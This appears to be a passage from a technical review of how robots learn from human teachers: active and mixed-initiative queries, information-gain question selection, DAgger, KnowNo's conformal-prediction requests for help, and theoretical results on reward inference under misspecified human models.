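Cakmak and Thomaz wrote Simon's questions in advance, and Simon did not learn from the answers. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to each type of question, but not which type teaches a robot most. It does give one good reason to use label queries. Simon showed people a valid way to pour cereal that none of the 18 participants had demonstrated, probably because its arm was hard to move into that position. A robot that learned only from their demonstrations would not have found it.

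### Who should choose the examples

Teachers' wish for control need not slow a robot's learning, because a good teacher, who already knows the rule, can choose better examples than a robot that has to search for it. *Mixed-Initiative Active Learning* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2011) shows this for rules like the one for a house, which an ideal teacher can teach in five examples. If each of the six features has two possible values, a learner that chooses every example itself needs at least ten questions to be sure of finding any rule of this kind, and could need as many as 64. Much of the difference comes from having to find a first house. Once the teacher has shown it one, the learner can change one feature at a time and finish in six questions.

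The teacher's second example saves the remaining questions by changing all the unimportant features at once. A learner can't risk this because it hasn't yet learned which features are unimportant. The ideal teacher's last three examples are the same as, or equivalent to, those an active learner would ask about. People tend to lose track of what they have covered when giving these last examples.

Cakmak and Thomaz therefore divided the work between teacher and robot. The teacher received advice about the first two examples, gave them, and then pressed an "Any questions?" button until the robot had no more questions. All ten people who taught a simulated robot this way taught it the exact rule, with about five examples. In an earlier test by Cakmak, where people received the full set of steps and the robot asked no questions, only three out of ten succeeded. Another ten people could press the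 button but received no advice about the first two examples, and their examples were significantly less informative.

*The Label Complexity of Mixed-Initiative Classifier Training* (Suh, Zhu and Amershi, 2016) tested a similar arrangement online with 481 people. Participants taught a "robot assistant" which car prices they would accept. In one task they would pay up to $19,000, and an ideal teacher needs only two examples: $19,000 is acceptable and $19,001 is not. In the other they would accept anything from $1,260 to $1,360, which takes an ideal teacher four examples. In the mixed version, the teacher could choose that many examples before the computer took over and asked about whatever was still unclear. Useless examples from the teacher would therefore add only two or four to the number the computer needed anyway. The table covers people who received no advice on how to teach.

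| | Teacher chooses | Computer asks | Teacher starts, computer finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest price: stopped too early | 15 of 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest price: average examples | not reported | 14 | 6.6 |
| Price range: stopped too early | 22 of 37 | 0 | 0 |
| Price range: average examples | not reported | 26 | 13.1 |

The computer needed 14 of its 26 questions about the price range to find one acceptable price, which any teacher could have given it at once. But many teachers who worked alone stopped before giving enough information. Others wasted examples on a typical price from the middle of the range, which the computer did not need.

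Fewer examples do not necessarily mean less effort. In the price range task, people answered 17.3 of the computer's questions a minute but came up with only 2.8 examples a minute themselves, so both methods took about a minute. People also mislabelled 4% of the computer's prices, compared with 2.2% of their own. Suh and colleagues suggest that people paid less attention to prices they had not chosen.

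Suh and colleagues excluded everyone who gave a wrong label. In the price range task, that left 20 people who had answered the computer's questions and 37 who had chosen all their own examples. Since the researchers assigned people at random, the exclusions probably fell most heavily on those with 26 questions to answer. A robot also has to learn from people who make mistakes, but the comparison leaves out the damage their errors would do.

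A robot can also express a preference and leave the decision to the teacher. In *Active Learning between a Robot Learner and a Human Teacher* (de Greeff, Delaunay and Belpaeme, 2012), 39 people taught a robot with a childlike face to sort animals into categories such as birds and reptiles. In each of 50 rounds, a touchscreen showed three animals and the teacher secretly picked one to teach. In one version, the robot looked at the animal least familiar to it and said something like "I would like to learn this". People picked that animal 56% of the time, compared with 32% when the robot expressed no preference. By the end, the robot that expressed a preference guessed the right animal 62.6% of the time, compared with 56.6% for the one that did not (p = 0.028). But teachers who followed the robot's preference more often were hardly more successful (r = 0.09), so it is unclear how much of the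 difference their choices explain.

### Recent studies of questions in ordinary language

Language models make it easier for a robot to phrase its own questions. Merker and colleagues' coffee-carrying robot combines a feature query with a demonstration query when it is unsure about the laptop. It looks for features that vary more across the demonstrations than they would if the teacher had been considering them, and uses a language model to set aside those that are unlikely to matter.

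Merker and colleagues report that these targeted requests recovered the teacher's reward function significantly better than random requests or more demonstrations. They also tested the method with people and a real robot arm. People gave more informative demonstrations after the robot explained what it was unsure about than after they watched it move or received no guidance.

In *EgoAsk*, Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2026) studied how much a robot's questions burden the person who answers them. Their household robot has to learn facts it cannot see, such as who owns a mug and what they drink from it. The teacher wears smart glasses that share her view with the robot, and a language model uses this view to choose and phrase spoken questions about the object in her hands. Eighteen people each put away three sets of five objects in a laboratory furnished like a home. For one set, they decided what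 to tell the robot. For another, they answered its questions after putting the objects away, and for the third, they answered while putting them away. The order varied between people.

| Average rating (1 to 7, higher is worse) | Teacher leads | Robot asks afterwards | Robot asks during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall workload | 3.13 | 3.01 | 3.09 |
| Burden of tracking what the robot still needs to know | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
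| Need to recall how they had handled the object | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |

Overall workload hardly changed, but when the robot asked questions, people worried much less about leaving something out, which Cakmak's early teachers could have done with Simon. Questions after the task made people think back to what they had done. Questions during the task seemed to interrupt them more, but the evidence for this is weak because the test across all three conditions was not significant (p = 0.096). Eleven of the 18 people liked questions during the task best, five preferred them afterwards and two preferred to lead.

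These preferences come from a short session in which the robot asked at most three questions about each object. The objects didn't belong to the participants, so people had to imagine their habits. Someone making breakfast in a hurry might mind the interruptions more. Hu and colleagues also left out the step in which the robot uses what it has learned to find the right object, so the ratings don't show whether asking questions made the robot more helpful.

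Questions may also change how carefully people check the result. *Is That Clear?* (2026) studied a text assistant rather than a robot and, like Hu and colleagues, found no significant change in mental effort. People who answered the assistant's clarifying questions felt better understood and saw less need to double-check its work, but they did not rate its responses as significantly more useful (5.6 out of 7, compared with 5.4 without questions). By contrast, Simon's teachers were cautious and kept teaching after the robot had learned the rule. If people react to a fluent robot as they did to the text assistant, its questions could lead them to stop checking too soon.

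## Calculating which question to ask and when to ask for help

Simon could discard every rule that an answer contradicted, because a toy either is a house or isn't. A robot learning how much its teacher cares about speed or distance has to estimate the weights in her reward function, which can take any value. She may also sometimes pick the motion she likes less, so the robot can't rule out any set of weights from a single answer. Researchers have therefore calculated how much a robot can expect to learn from each question, given how reliably a person could answer it. A robot can use similar calculations to decide when to stop in the middle of a task and ask for help.

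### What an answer is worth

In a preference query, the robot shows two motions and the person picks the one she prefers. The robot then updates its belief by Bayes' rule, usually assuming that she is Boltzmann-rational. With β = 1, she picks the better motion 90% of the time if its reward is 2.2 points higher, and 60% of the time if its reward is 0.4 points higher.

To compare questions before asking them, the robot needs a measure of uncertainty. The standard one is entropy, written H. For two possible answers with probabilities p and 1 − p,

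H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This gives 1 bit when the answers are equally likely and 0 when one of them is certain. The expected information gain of a question is

gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | reward function)

H(answer) is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will choose. The average, taken over all the candidate reward functions, measures how unpredictable her answer would remain even if the robot knew what she wanted. The best questions are therefore ones whose answers the robot can't predict but the person finds easy to give.

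Suppose a robot considers "keep away from the laptop" and "be quick" equally likely, and shows its teacher a wide path and a short one. The two reward functions predict opposite answers, so the uncertainty about her answer, H(answer), is 1 bit. If she follows her reward function 90% of the time, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the question yields 0.53 bits. If the paths look so alike that she follows it only 60% of the time, 0.97 bits remain and the question yields 0.03 bits. The robot would need at least 19 of the 60% questions to expect to learn as much as it would from one 90% question.

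### Why the biggest change in belief can be the wrong target

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) used a different measure, volume removal. They treat the possible reward functions as a volume, with more weight on the likelier ones. Each answer reduces the weight of the reward functions that made it improbable, and the robot asks the question it expects to remove the most weight. The robot also generates the two motions that the person compares. In simulated driving, this method reached the desired reward function faster than methods that did not choose their questions or did not generate new motions.

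Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, found a flaw in this measure. For two motions, the score works out as

volume removed = 1 − P(she picks the first)² − P(she picks the second)²

where each P is the robot's overall prediction. The score cannot exceed 0.5, and it reaches 0.5 whenever the robot thinks both answers equally likely, whatever the reason. Applied to the laptop example, the two measures give:

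| Question | Volume removed | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly different paths (90% reliable) | 0.5 | 0.53 bits |
| Similar paths (60% reliable) | 0.5 | 0.03 bits |
| Identical paths (50% reliable) | 0.5 | 0 bits |

Maximising volume removal therefore does not stop a robot from showing the same motion twice. Bıyık and colleagues suggest that the method had worked in practice because the highest-scoring question is hard to find. The computer tends to settle for a question that only scores better than similar ones, and this question may be more informative than the highest-scoring one. Even then, it can be very hard to answer. If a robot has only narrowed the right speed to between 0 and 10 metres per second, it might ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1.

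Bıyık and colleagues found that information gain led to faster learning than volume removal in all four settings they tried with simulated people. They then asked 15 people about a simulated car and a simulated robot that throws objects into baskets, and 12 people about a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order. People found the information gain questions easier in all three cases. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour learned from those questions. The researchers did not compare learned behaviour on the real arm because computing its best motion would have taken too long. Participants ranked the features in advance to keep their answers consistent, which may have made them more reliable than ordinary users.

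Both methods plan only one question ahead. Bıyık and colleagues prove a limit on how much information this loses when the robot chooses from a finite list and calculates the information gain exactly. For example, asking three times as many questions as the best possible sequence contains would yield at least 95% as much information as that sequence. However, according to *CRED* (2025), choosing from motions generated in advance may leave some features unexplored, so the learned reward function may not carry over to a new place. Its method therefore designs environments for the questions as well as choosing the motions.

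A robot can also subtract a penalty for each question from the information it would gain, and stop asking when no question gains more than its penalty. Bıyık and colleagues prove that this is the right time to stop, because no later question can be worth more than the best one available now. Someone still has to set the penalty by deciding how many bits a minute of the teacher's time is worth. With a penalty of 0.1 bits, the robot would ask about the clearly different paths but not the similar ones.

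### Questions that show the teacher what the robot has learned

Information gain measures only what the robot learns. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a robot that has learned to stack dishes but not how high to carry them. It can get a clear answer about height by showing one low path that stacks the dishes and one high path that doesn't, but the person watching may wrongly conclude that it hasn't learned about stacking either. If both paths stack the dishes, but one starts low and ends high and the other starts high and ends low, the person can see what the robot is unsure of. However, both paths have the same average height, so the robot learns nothing new from the person's answer.

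Habibian and colleagues have the robot choose the question that maximises

information gain + λ × P(the person believes what the robot has really learned)

The number λ sets how much weight the robot gives to keeping its teacher informed. To predict what she believes, the robot assumes that she looks at its last few questions and concludes that it is sure of the features that hardly vary between them and unsure of the rest. In the dishes example, it might show her two paths that both stack the dishes, one that stays low and one that starts high before coming down.

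The researchers first tested the assumption about what people infer. Fifty people online watched questions that the robot had chosen only to reveal what it had learned, and they correctly judged which features it was sure of. This test did not compare those questions with ordinary ones, but two small studies with a real robot arm did.

In the first of these studies, ten people taught three tasks with each method. They found the combined questions easier and more revealing than questions chosen for information gain alone. They were about equally satisfied with what the robot learned from each method (p = 0.233), but ten people are too few to establish that both methods work equally well.

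Another ten people taught a robot to put a cup on a shelf, not knowing that the researchers had prevented it from learning which cup to pick up. People recognised that it hadn't learned this when the robot asked the combined questions, but when it asked questions chosen only for information gain, they were unsure about everything, including two preferences it had learned. The same people also taught the dish task and could stop whenever they thought the robot was ready. The robot typically needed two to four answers, but people who saw the combined questions stopped after about six, and those who saw the other questions kept going to the limit of 12.

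As the robot becomes more certain of the reward function, its information gain approaches zero, but Habibian and colleagues' robot keeps asking questions, mainly to show what it has learned. A stopping rule that weighs only the robot's information gain against the burden of asking would eliminate those questions. The teacher would answer fewer questions but might not know that the robot was ready, much as Simon's teachers kept going after the robot had learned what they were teaching.

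A revealing question can also expose a mistake. If a robot has confidently learned to carry dishes too high, both motions it shows will be too high, and the teacher can see the problem. But she can't tell the robot that both are wrong by picking one of them.

### Choosing a type of question, or none

A robot may do better to ask for a different kind of answer. In *Towards Intelligent Arbitration of Diverse Active Learning Queries*, Bullard, Thomaz and Chernova built a learner that chooses among demonstration, label and feature queries. It has to recognise objects for preparing lunch, such as a main dish or a piece of fruit. It can ask for an example of fruit, what a particular object is, or which features help tell the categories apart.

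The learner has no set of correct answers to test itself on, so it scores itself on how far apart its probabilities are for the most likely and least likely examples of each category, and on how evenly its examples cover the categories. It simulates the possible answers to each question and asks the best question only if it expects the answer to raise its score. A high score does not guarantee that the learner is right, since one that confidently mistakes drinks for fruit would also have widely separated probabilities.

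Bullard and colleagues compared this learner with others that followed fixed rules, chose questions at random, or asked for only labels or only demonstrations. In the easier of two tasks, performance levelled off after about 20 questions for learners that asked about features early, and after about 40 for those that never did. A learner that chose at random improved sharply once it happened to ask about features. These results support asking about features, as people mostly did when Cakmak and Thomaz put them in the learner's place.

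In the harder task, objects changed as someone prepared lunch, so pasta might be in a box, a pot or a bowl. The learner that could choose to ask nothing did best when the scene changed only every 20 turns. In one run, it spread its 60 questions over 374 turns, while the others used all of theirs in the first 60, so it saw about 19 versions of the scene compared with their three. This supports waiting for something new before asking, but a simple rule to ask only after a change might have worked just as well.

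The learner's patience also meant that it spent a larger share of its questions requesting demonstrations, which usually take a teacher more time. These requests made up 52% of its questions in that task, compared with 13% for the learners with fixed rules. One of the researchers answered all the questions, so the experiment does not show how ordinary teachers would cope.

### Mistakes that build up during a task

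Bullard and colleagues' learner could wait because the delay made nothing worse, but a moving robot may have to ask before a small mistake leads to a larger one.

This is a particular danger with behavioural cloning, because a mistake can take the robot somewhere its teacher never went. Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step and cannot recover from one. Over 100 steps, it will spend about 37 steps off course on average, compared with one step if it could recover immediately. Over 200 steps, the average rises to 114.

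DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, is a method that Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell introduced in 2011 to give the robot the examples it lacks. In outline, it works as follows:

1. The robot learns a policy from the teacher's demonstrations.
2. It tries the task with this policy and records the situations it reaches, including those that follow a mistake.
3. The teacher says what she would have done in each of these situations.
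4. The robot adds her answers to its examples, learns a new policy and tries again.

If the robot can learn to match the teacher's answers in the situations it actually reaches, its total error grows roughly in proportion to the length of the task, whereas with behavioural cloning it can grow with the square of the length. But the robot has to make mistakes to learn from them, which can be dangerous outside a simulation. The teacher also has to choose actions without seeing their effect. Someone turning a steering wheel that doesn't control the car may easily turn it too far, which is the type of error MIND MELD tries to correct.

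It is more natural for a person to take control when she sees a problem. Each intervention gives the robot new examples of the right action, as Habibian and colleagues explain in their later review of robot communication. But the person has to keep watching and spot the problem early enough to prevent it.

A robot that asks for help lets its teacher do something else in the meantime, but it will not ask about a mistake it is confident in. If it relies only on requests, it may keep repeating an error that any onlooker would have stopped. Requests also produce different examples from takeovers, because the robot asks when it is unsure and the teacher takes over when she is worried.

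### KnowNo and a guarantee for requests

A robot can decide when to ask only if its confidence says something about its accuracy. This is a problem for robots that use a large language model to plan, because the model can be confident and wrong. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, developed KnowNo to deal with it. In one of their examples, a person tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. KnowNo handles this in four steps:

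1. The language model reads a description of the scene and writes four possible next actions. The system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a probability of being right.
3. The robot keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.
4. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. If there are more, it asks the person to choose.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method for turning uncertain predictions into sets that contain the right answer at a chosen rate. The designers first collect N example situations and label the correct option in each. For every example, they calculate

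score = 1 − (the model's probability for the correct option)

They then sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, where ε is the error rate they will accept. With 400 examples and ε = 0.15, this is the 341st score. If that score is 0.8, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2. It would ask about the bowls if the model gave 0.55 to the plastic one and 0.30 to the metal one, but it would use the plastic bowl without asking if the model gave it 0.9.

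The method guarantees that

P(the correct option is in the set) ≥ 1 − ε

If the person always picks the correct option when the robot offers it, the robot will succeed in at least 1 − ε of new tasks. This guarantee is an average over all the example sets the designers might have collected. Ren and colleagues used a slightly stricter threshold so that they could be 99% sure the guarantee held for the set they had. For tasks with several steps, they set the threshold using the model's lowest probability for a correct option at any step.

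The model's probabilities do not have to be accurate. A poor model produces larger sets, so the robot asks for help more often. In a kitchen task with a target of 85%, the robot asked in 67% of cases with Google's PaLM-2L and 86% with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which tended to be biased towards certain letters in the list of options. Both models are now old, and with a newer one the robot might reach the same target while asking less often.

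The guarantee depends on other assumptions. New situations must come from the same distribution as the examples, so it may not hold if a robot calibrated in an office moves to somebody's home. The description must cover everything relevant in the scene, the robot must be able to carry out the chosen action, and the person must answer correctly. The guarantee is also an average over tasks, so a robot with a target of 85% could succeed at nearly all its easy tasks and fail at most of the dangerous ones, sometimes without asking for help.

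Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with a simpler method, which adds options from most to least probable until their combined probability reaches a threshold. They adjusted this threshold so that both methods would choose correct plans equally often. The target rate was 75% in a test where a robot arm sorted toy food over several steps, and 85% in a test where a mobile robot moved objects around an office kitchen.

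| | KnowNo | Simpler method | No help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food: steps with a request | 58% | 72% | 0% |
| Sorting food: trials with a request | 92% | 100% | 0% |
| Sorting food: successful trials | 74% | 72% | 38% |
| Kitchen: tasks with a request | 67% | 81% | 0% |
| Kitchen: successful tasks | 76% | 75% | 51% |

Ren and colleagues report that KnowNo reduced the help needed by 10–24%, with the largest reductions in simulation. On the real robots, it cut requests by 14 percentage points in the kitchen and by the same amount per step when sorting food. It still asked for help in 92% of the sorting trials, so a person would have had to stay nearby. In the kitchen, the robot chose a correct plan 87% of the time, which met the target, but completed only 76% of the tasks. The gap comes from assuming that the robot can carry out what it plans.

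The researchers also assumed that people would give good answers. In the sorting test, the simulated person always preferred healthy food. Real people can misread the options or answer carelessly, as some of Suh and colleagues' participants did. If people answered one in ten of the kitchen robot's requests wrongly, up to seven more tasks in every 100 would fail. A simulated person also answers at once, so the experiments did not measure how long a robot would have to wait or how well someone would answer when interrupted at other work.

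### Requests from robots that generate their own movements

Later systems have extended KnowNo to tasks with subgoals and to teams of robots, but they still choose among actions described in words. A vision-language-action model instead turns camera images and an instruction directly into the robot's movements, so it has no short list of options to offer a person. It outputs a long series of tokens, small units of code that translate into motion, and an error can develop gradually over many of them.

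Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025), in *INSIGHT*, trained a small separate model to predict when a robot that generates its movements as tokens needs help. For each token, the model receives four measures of the robot's uncertainty, including the entropy of the distribution over possible tokens. It uses the changes in these measures over a step, a short burst of movement, to estimate the probability that the robot should ask for help instead of carrying out the step.

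The researchers trained this predictor in two ways. In one, an expert judged for each step whether the planned movement would advance the task. In the other, the predictor learned only whether the whole attempt had succeeded or failed, which is much cheaper to record but does not show where the problem began. They collected attempts by a real arm at four tasks in a toy kitchen, such as lifting a carrot, and further attempts in simulation. One comparison also included a version of conformal prediction that used entropy:

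| Average | Conformal prediction | Expert labels for each step | Success or failure only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps with a request in failed attempts | 11.8% | 47.2% | 10.5% |
| Steps with a request in successful attempts | 3.1% | 4.7% | 0.8% |
| Steps before the first request in failed attempts | 6.9 | 5.6 | 7.9 |

With expert labels, the predictor asked for help far more often in attempts that failed and only slightly more often in those that succeeded. But the number of requests may exaggerate its usefulness. Once the carrot has rolled out of reach, every later movement is useless, so the predictor can correctly ask for help many times after the best moment to ask has passed. The first request came only about one step earlier than with conformal prediction, a difference smaller than the variation between tests.

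Karli and colleagues judged the requests for help by comparing them with the labels, and nobody had to respond. Their results therefore don't show whether a person could take over in time, or whether the robot would do better next time after seeing what she did. The team describes learning from this help as a later stage of its programme.

For a request to be useful, the robot also has to tell the person what to do. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) describes an earlier method by Tellex and colleagues in which a robot chooses its words by predicting how a listener will understand them. If there are two bowls, it can specify which one it needs. But according to the paper, earlier studies had not tested how the same request works for people who know different amounts about the scene or the robot's controls. Someone who has watched the whole task may need only a short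 request, while someone who comes in from another room may need to hear what the robot was trying to do and what went wrong. A robot can use the probability from Karli and colleagues' predictor to decide when to call, but that probability doesn't include any of these details.

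## Mathematical results on learning with a wrong model of the person

A robot that calculates which question to ask, or when to stop asking, relies on its model of the person. If that model is wrong, the robot can become confident in the wrong reward function and stop asking for the evidence that would correct it.

Suppose a teacher wants a robot to keep a cup away from her laptop, but takes the short path past it herself out of habit. The robot considers "avoid the laptop" and "be quick" equally likely. Under "avoid the laptop", the short path is worth 0 and the long path 1. Under "be quick", the short path is worth 1 and the long path 0. If the robot assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational, seeing the short path once changes its belief to

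P(avoid the laptop | short path) = 1 / (1 + exp(β))

This is 27% if β = 1 and 0.7% if β = 5.

The robot's error grows each time it sees her take the short path. Each observation divides the odds on "avoid the laptop" by exp(β), so a low β slows the error but doesn't prevent it. Five short paths at β = 1 leave the belief at 0.7%, the same as one short path at β = 5. If her habit has nothing to do with what she wants, the belief should stay at 50%, but the robot can keep it there only if it knows which of her choices are habits.

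### Several explanations for the same behaviour

The robot could try to learn the person's habits and mistakes along with her aims, instead of assuming them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone is not enough to separate the two. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns her aims into actions and includes all her biases. The robot sees only the resulting policy, p(R). This holds even if the robot knows the policy perfectly, for every situation, so further observation cannot help.

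If a teacher always goes wide around the laptop, at least four explanations fit:

| How she turns aims into actions | What she wants |
|---|---|
| She always picks the best action | Distance from the laptop (R) |
| She always picks the worst action | Closeness to the laptop (−R) |
| She goes wide whatever she wants | Nothing in particular (a reward of 0 for everything) |
| She picks whatever pays most at once | To do exactly what she does (1 for each action she takes, 0 for any other) |

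All four predict the same behaviour everywhere, but a robot that accepted the second would carry the cup as close to the laptop as it could. The Boltzmann rule has the same ambiguity because it depends only on β multiplied by the value of each option, and that product is the same if both change sign. No observation could rule out the reversed explanation, but a designer can do so by assuming that β is positive.

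When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and show that choosing the simplest explanation does not help here. Turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) takes only two minus signs, so the two are about equally simple. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with an informal argument, that the last two explanations in the table are simpler than any realistic one. Every explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce her policy, and these two contain almost nothing else. A realistic explanation would also have to specify her biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine.

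They also use an earlier theorem to show how badly the robot could perform because of this ignorance. For any policy the robot follows, there is some reward function under which that policy falls short of the best one by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the problem is hopeless. People constantly judge each other's aims and mistakes and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they did not get from observation. A robot could start from similar assumptions, which can be modest. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a condition found by van der Laan and colleagues. If one policy is known to have an expected reward of zero in every state, the learner can identify the reward function exactly, given a standard model of how people choose.

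Other kinds of evidence can also help show what a person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice holding a very strong hand in a poker game against Bob. She calls instead of folding. She may want to win and be judging her chances from the cards, or she may want Bob to win and have concluded from his confident play that his hand is even better. Her reasoning differs between the two cases, so someone who could follow it and knew what it meant could tell which outcome she wanted. Seeing what she does when she already knows Bob's hand would also help.

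In practice, a robot can easily exclude the reversed explanation by asking its teacher what she wants. If she says that she wants the cup kept away from the laptop, that should settle the matter, as long as the robot assumes that people usually say what they mean, since a perfectly irrational speaker would say the opposite. It is harder to tell a teacher who does not care about the distance from one who was not paying attention to it, so Merker and colleagues' robot asks for new demonstrations.

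### Which wrong assumptions are harmless

Designers have to assume something about the person, so they need to know which mistakes matter. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied the three most common models:

- **Optimal:** the person always takes a best action.
- **Boltzmann-rational:** she follows the usual rule with reliability β, where an action's value assumes that she acts perfectly afterwards.
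- **Maximum causal entropy:** she maximises her reward plus a bonus for keeping her choices unpredictable. A number α sets the size of the bonus. It also covers her future choices, so she may prefer a move that keeps many options open to one that earns more.

They define robustness as follows. Let f be the rule that the robot thinks turns rewards into behaviour, and g the rule that the person really follows. If her true reward function is R, then with unlimited data the robot settles on some reward function R′ that satisfies

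f(R′) = g(R)

The robot's model is robust to the error if R′ is always equivalent to R. Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The weaker one requires R and R′ to have the same best policies, while the stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

| The robot's model | Errors it tolerates if only the best policies matter | Errors it tolerates if the whole ranking matters |
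|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, as long as she takes the best actions most often and every other action sometimes | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong α, and some others that are hard to describe | A wrong α |

The model that assumes the person always acts optimally does worst. Even when that assumption is correct, the model cannot recover the whole ranking of actions, because a person who always takes the best action gives no information about how the others compare.

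A wrong β is harmless here because behaviour depends only on β multiplied by the reward. If the person's β is 1 and the robot assumes 5, it infers a reward function one-fifth of the true size, which ranks policies in the same order. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about its own model of the expert. A wrong β did so much damage in the laptop example because the robot could not rescale the rewards and had only one observation. If the teacher were Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, she would take the long path 73% of the time. A robot that assumed β = 5 would be far too confident at first, but enough observations would lead it to the right answer.

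A teacher acting out of habit takes the short path most often, even though it is not the best one for her. This breaks the condition in the Boltzmann row of the table, and more data will not help. Random mistakes harm this model much less than systematic ones.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor. Suppose a person can have 1 point now or 3 points two steps later. With a discount factor of 0.5, she values the later points at only 0.75, so she takes the single point. A robot that assumes her discount factor is 0.9 will infer that the later option is worth less than 1.23 points to her before discounting. If her impatience is a mistake she would like help with, the robot will repeat it. Skalse and Abate found this result surprising because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

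The models are just as sensitive to a wrong assumption about what each action does. Even with a correct human model, the learned reward function may be wrong if the effects of actions change, for example because the robot gets a new arm. The reward function does carry over to a new starting state. If the robot's description of the state includes the laptop's position, moving the laptop changes only the starting state.

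These results require exact agreement, so a robot fails even if its discount factor is only slightly off. Skalse and Abate expect a small error to have a small effect, but leave the proof to later work. The robot may get no warning when its model fails. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that when people do not choose as the model assumes, the method still produces a well-defined reward function, but it may not be the one those people have.

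### How much damage a small error can do

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how the size of the error in the human model affects the error in the inferred reward. Their robot chooses the reward parameters that make the person's observed actions most probable under its model. They measure the error in the model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

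KL = average of log (true probability of an action / probability under the model)

The average is over the actions that the person really takes, and the KL divergence is zero if the model is exactly right.

The first theorem shows that a model very close to the real person can still lead the robot to infer a badly wrong reward. Take any task with continuous actions, any human model, any set of demonstrations and any limit on the KL divergence, however small. There is a possible person who stays within that limit in every state and for every reward function, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half of its largest possible value. The demonstrations are not flukes in the obvious sense, since each one is the person's single most probable action.

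A simple case shows why. A person picks a number between 0 and 1. She prefers low numbers when the reward parameter θ is near 0 and high numbers when it is near 1. The robot sees her pick 1 and infers that θ is near 1. But θ is actually near 0, and she picked 1 because she greatly overvalues a tiny interval around it. The KL divergence averages over everything she might do, so the narrower this interval is, the less it adds to the divergence. But the robot's only observation falls inside the interval. The general proof puts a similar narrow spike in the person's valuation at every action in the data, then picks a true reward function far from the one the robot inferred.

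Real people are unlikely to be biased at exactly the actions that a robot happens to observe. The spikes are also so narrow that such a person would hardly ever pick an action inside one, even though those actions are individually the most probable. Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial. It still proves that predicting people well on average does not by itself guarantee a good estimate of what they want.

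Their second theorem gives a condition that rules out such cases. The logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the reward parameters, must form a single hill that curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. (The technical term is strong log-concavity.) Then

average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2 / c) × KL

Here the KL divergence covers only the true reward function and the states that the person really visits. With plenty of data, the reasoning is short:

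1. The robot's estimate is at the top of the hill. If the true parameters are a distance d away, they must be at least (c/2)d² lower.
2. No model can predict the person's actions better, on average, than her true policy does. At the true parameters, the robot's model falls short of that policy by exactly the KL divergence, so the top of the hill can be at most that much higher.
3. So (c/2)d² cannot exceed the KL divergence, which gives the bound.

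Hong and colleagues' published proof is longer. One step averages over actions chosen under the inferred reward, although the data come from actions chosen under the true reward. The shorter argument works without that step.

The bound is useful only if c is not too small. With a KL divergence of 0.05, it limits the average squared error to 0.05 if c = 2, but only to 1 if c = 0.1.

The condition roughly means that if raising a reward parameter makes an action less attractive, raising it further cannot make the action attractive again. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making the chocolate better will not change her mind. But ordinary tasks can break the condition. In Hong and colleagues' example, a person in the middle of a small grid should move up if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not if θ is in between.

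They also derive limits on the KL divergence for two specific biases: false beliefs about what actions do, and short-sightedness. Both limits grow in proportion to the size of the bias, but they can be very loose. For short-sightedness, the limit is

KL ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ₁ − γ₂| / [(1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)]

where γ₁ and γ₂ are the assumed and true discount factors. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8, this comes to 40. By comparison, a robot that thinks a person picks among four actions at random, when she always picks the same one, has a KL divergence of only 1.4.

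This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's finding that no standard model is robust to a wrong discount factor. Skalse and Abate require the best policies to be exactly right, whereas Hong and colleagues bound the error in the reward parameters. Even a small error in those parameters may lead to very different behaviour in a new environment. Hong and colleagues measured the parameters because they could not have proved any limit on performance without knowing where the robot would be used.

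### Recent work with weaker assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that every theory must make assumptions about the person, but several papers from 2025 and 2026 weaken the usual ones. Most earlier work assumes that the person's policy does not change. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops this assumption and studies how to infer the preferences of someone who is still learning the task, as many teachers are when they first control a robot arm. According to the paper, an earlier study of people who learn while a robot assists them made stronger assumptions about how they learn and did not infer the reward function itself.

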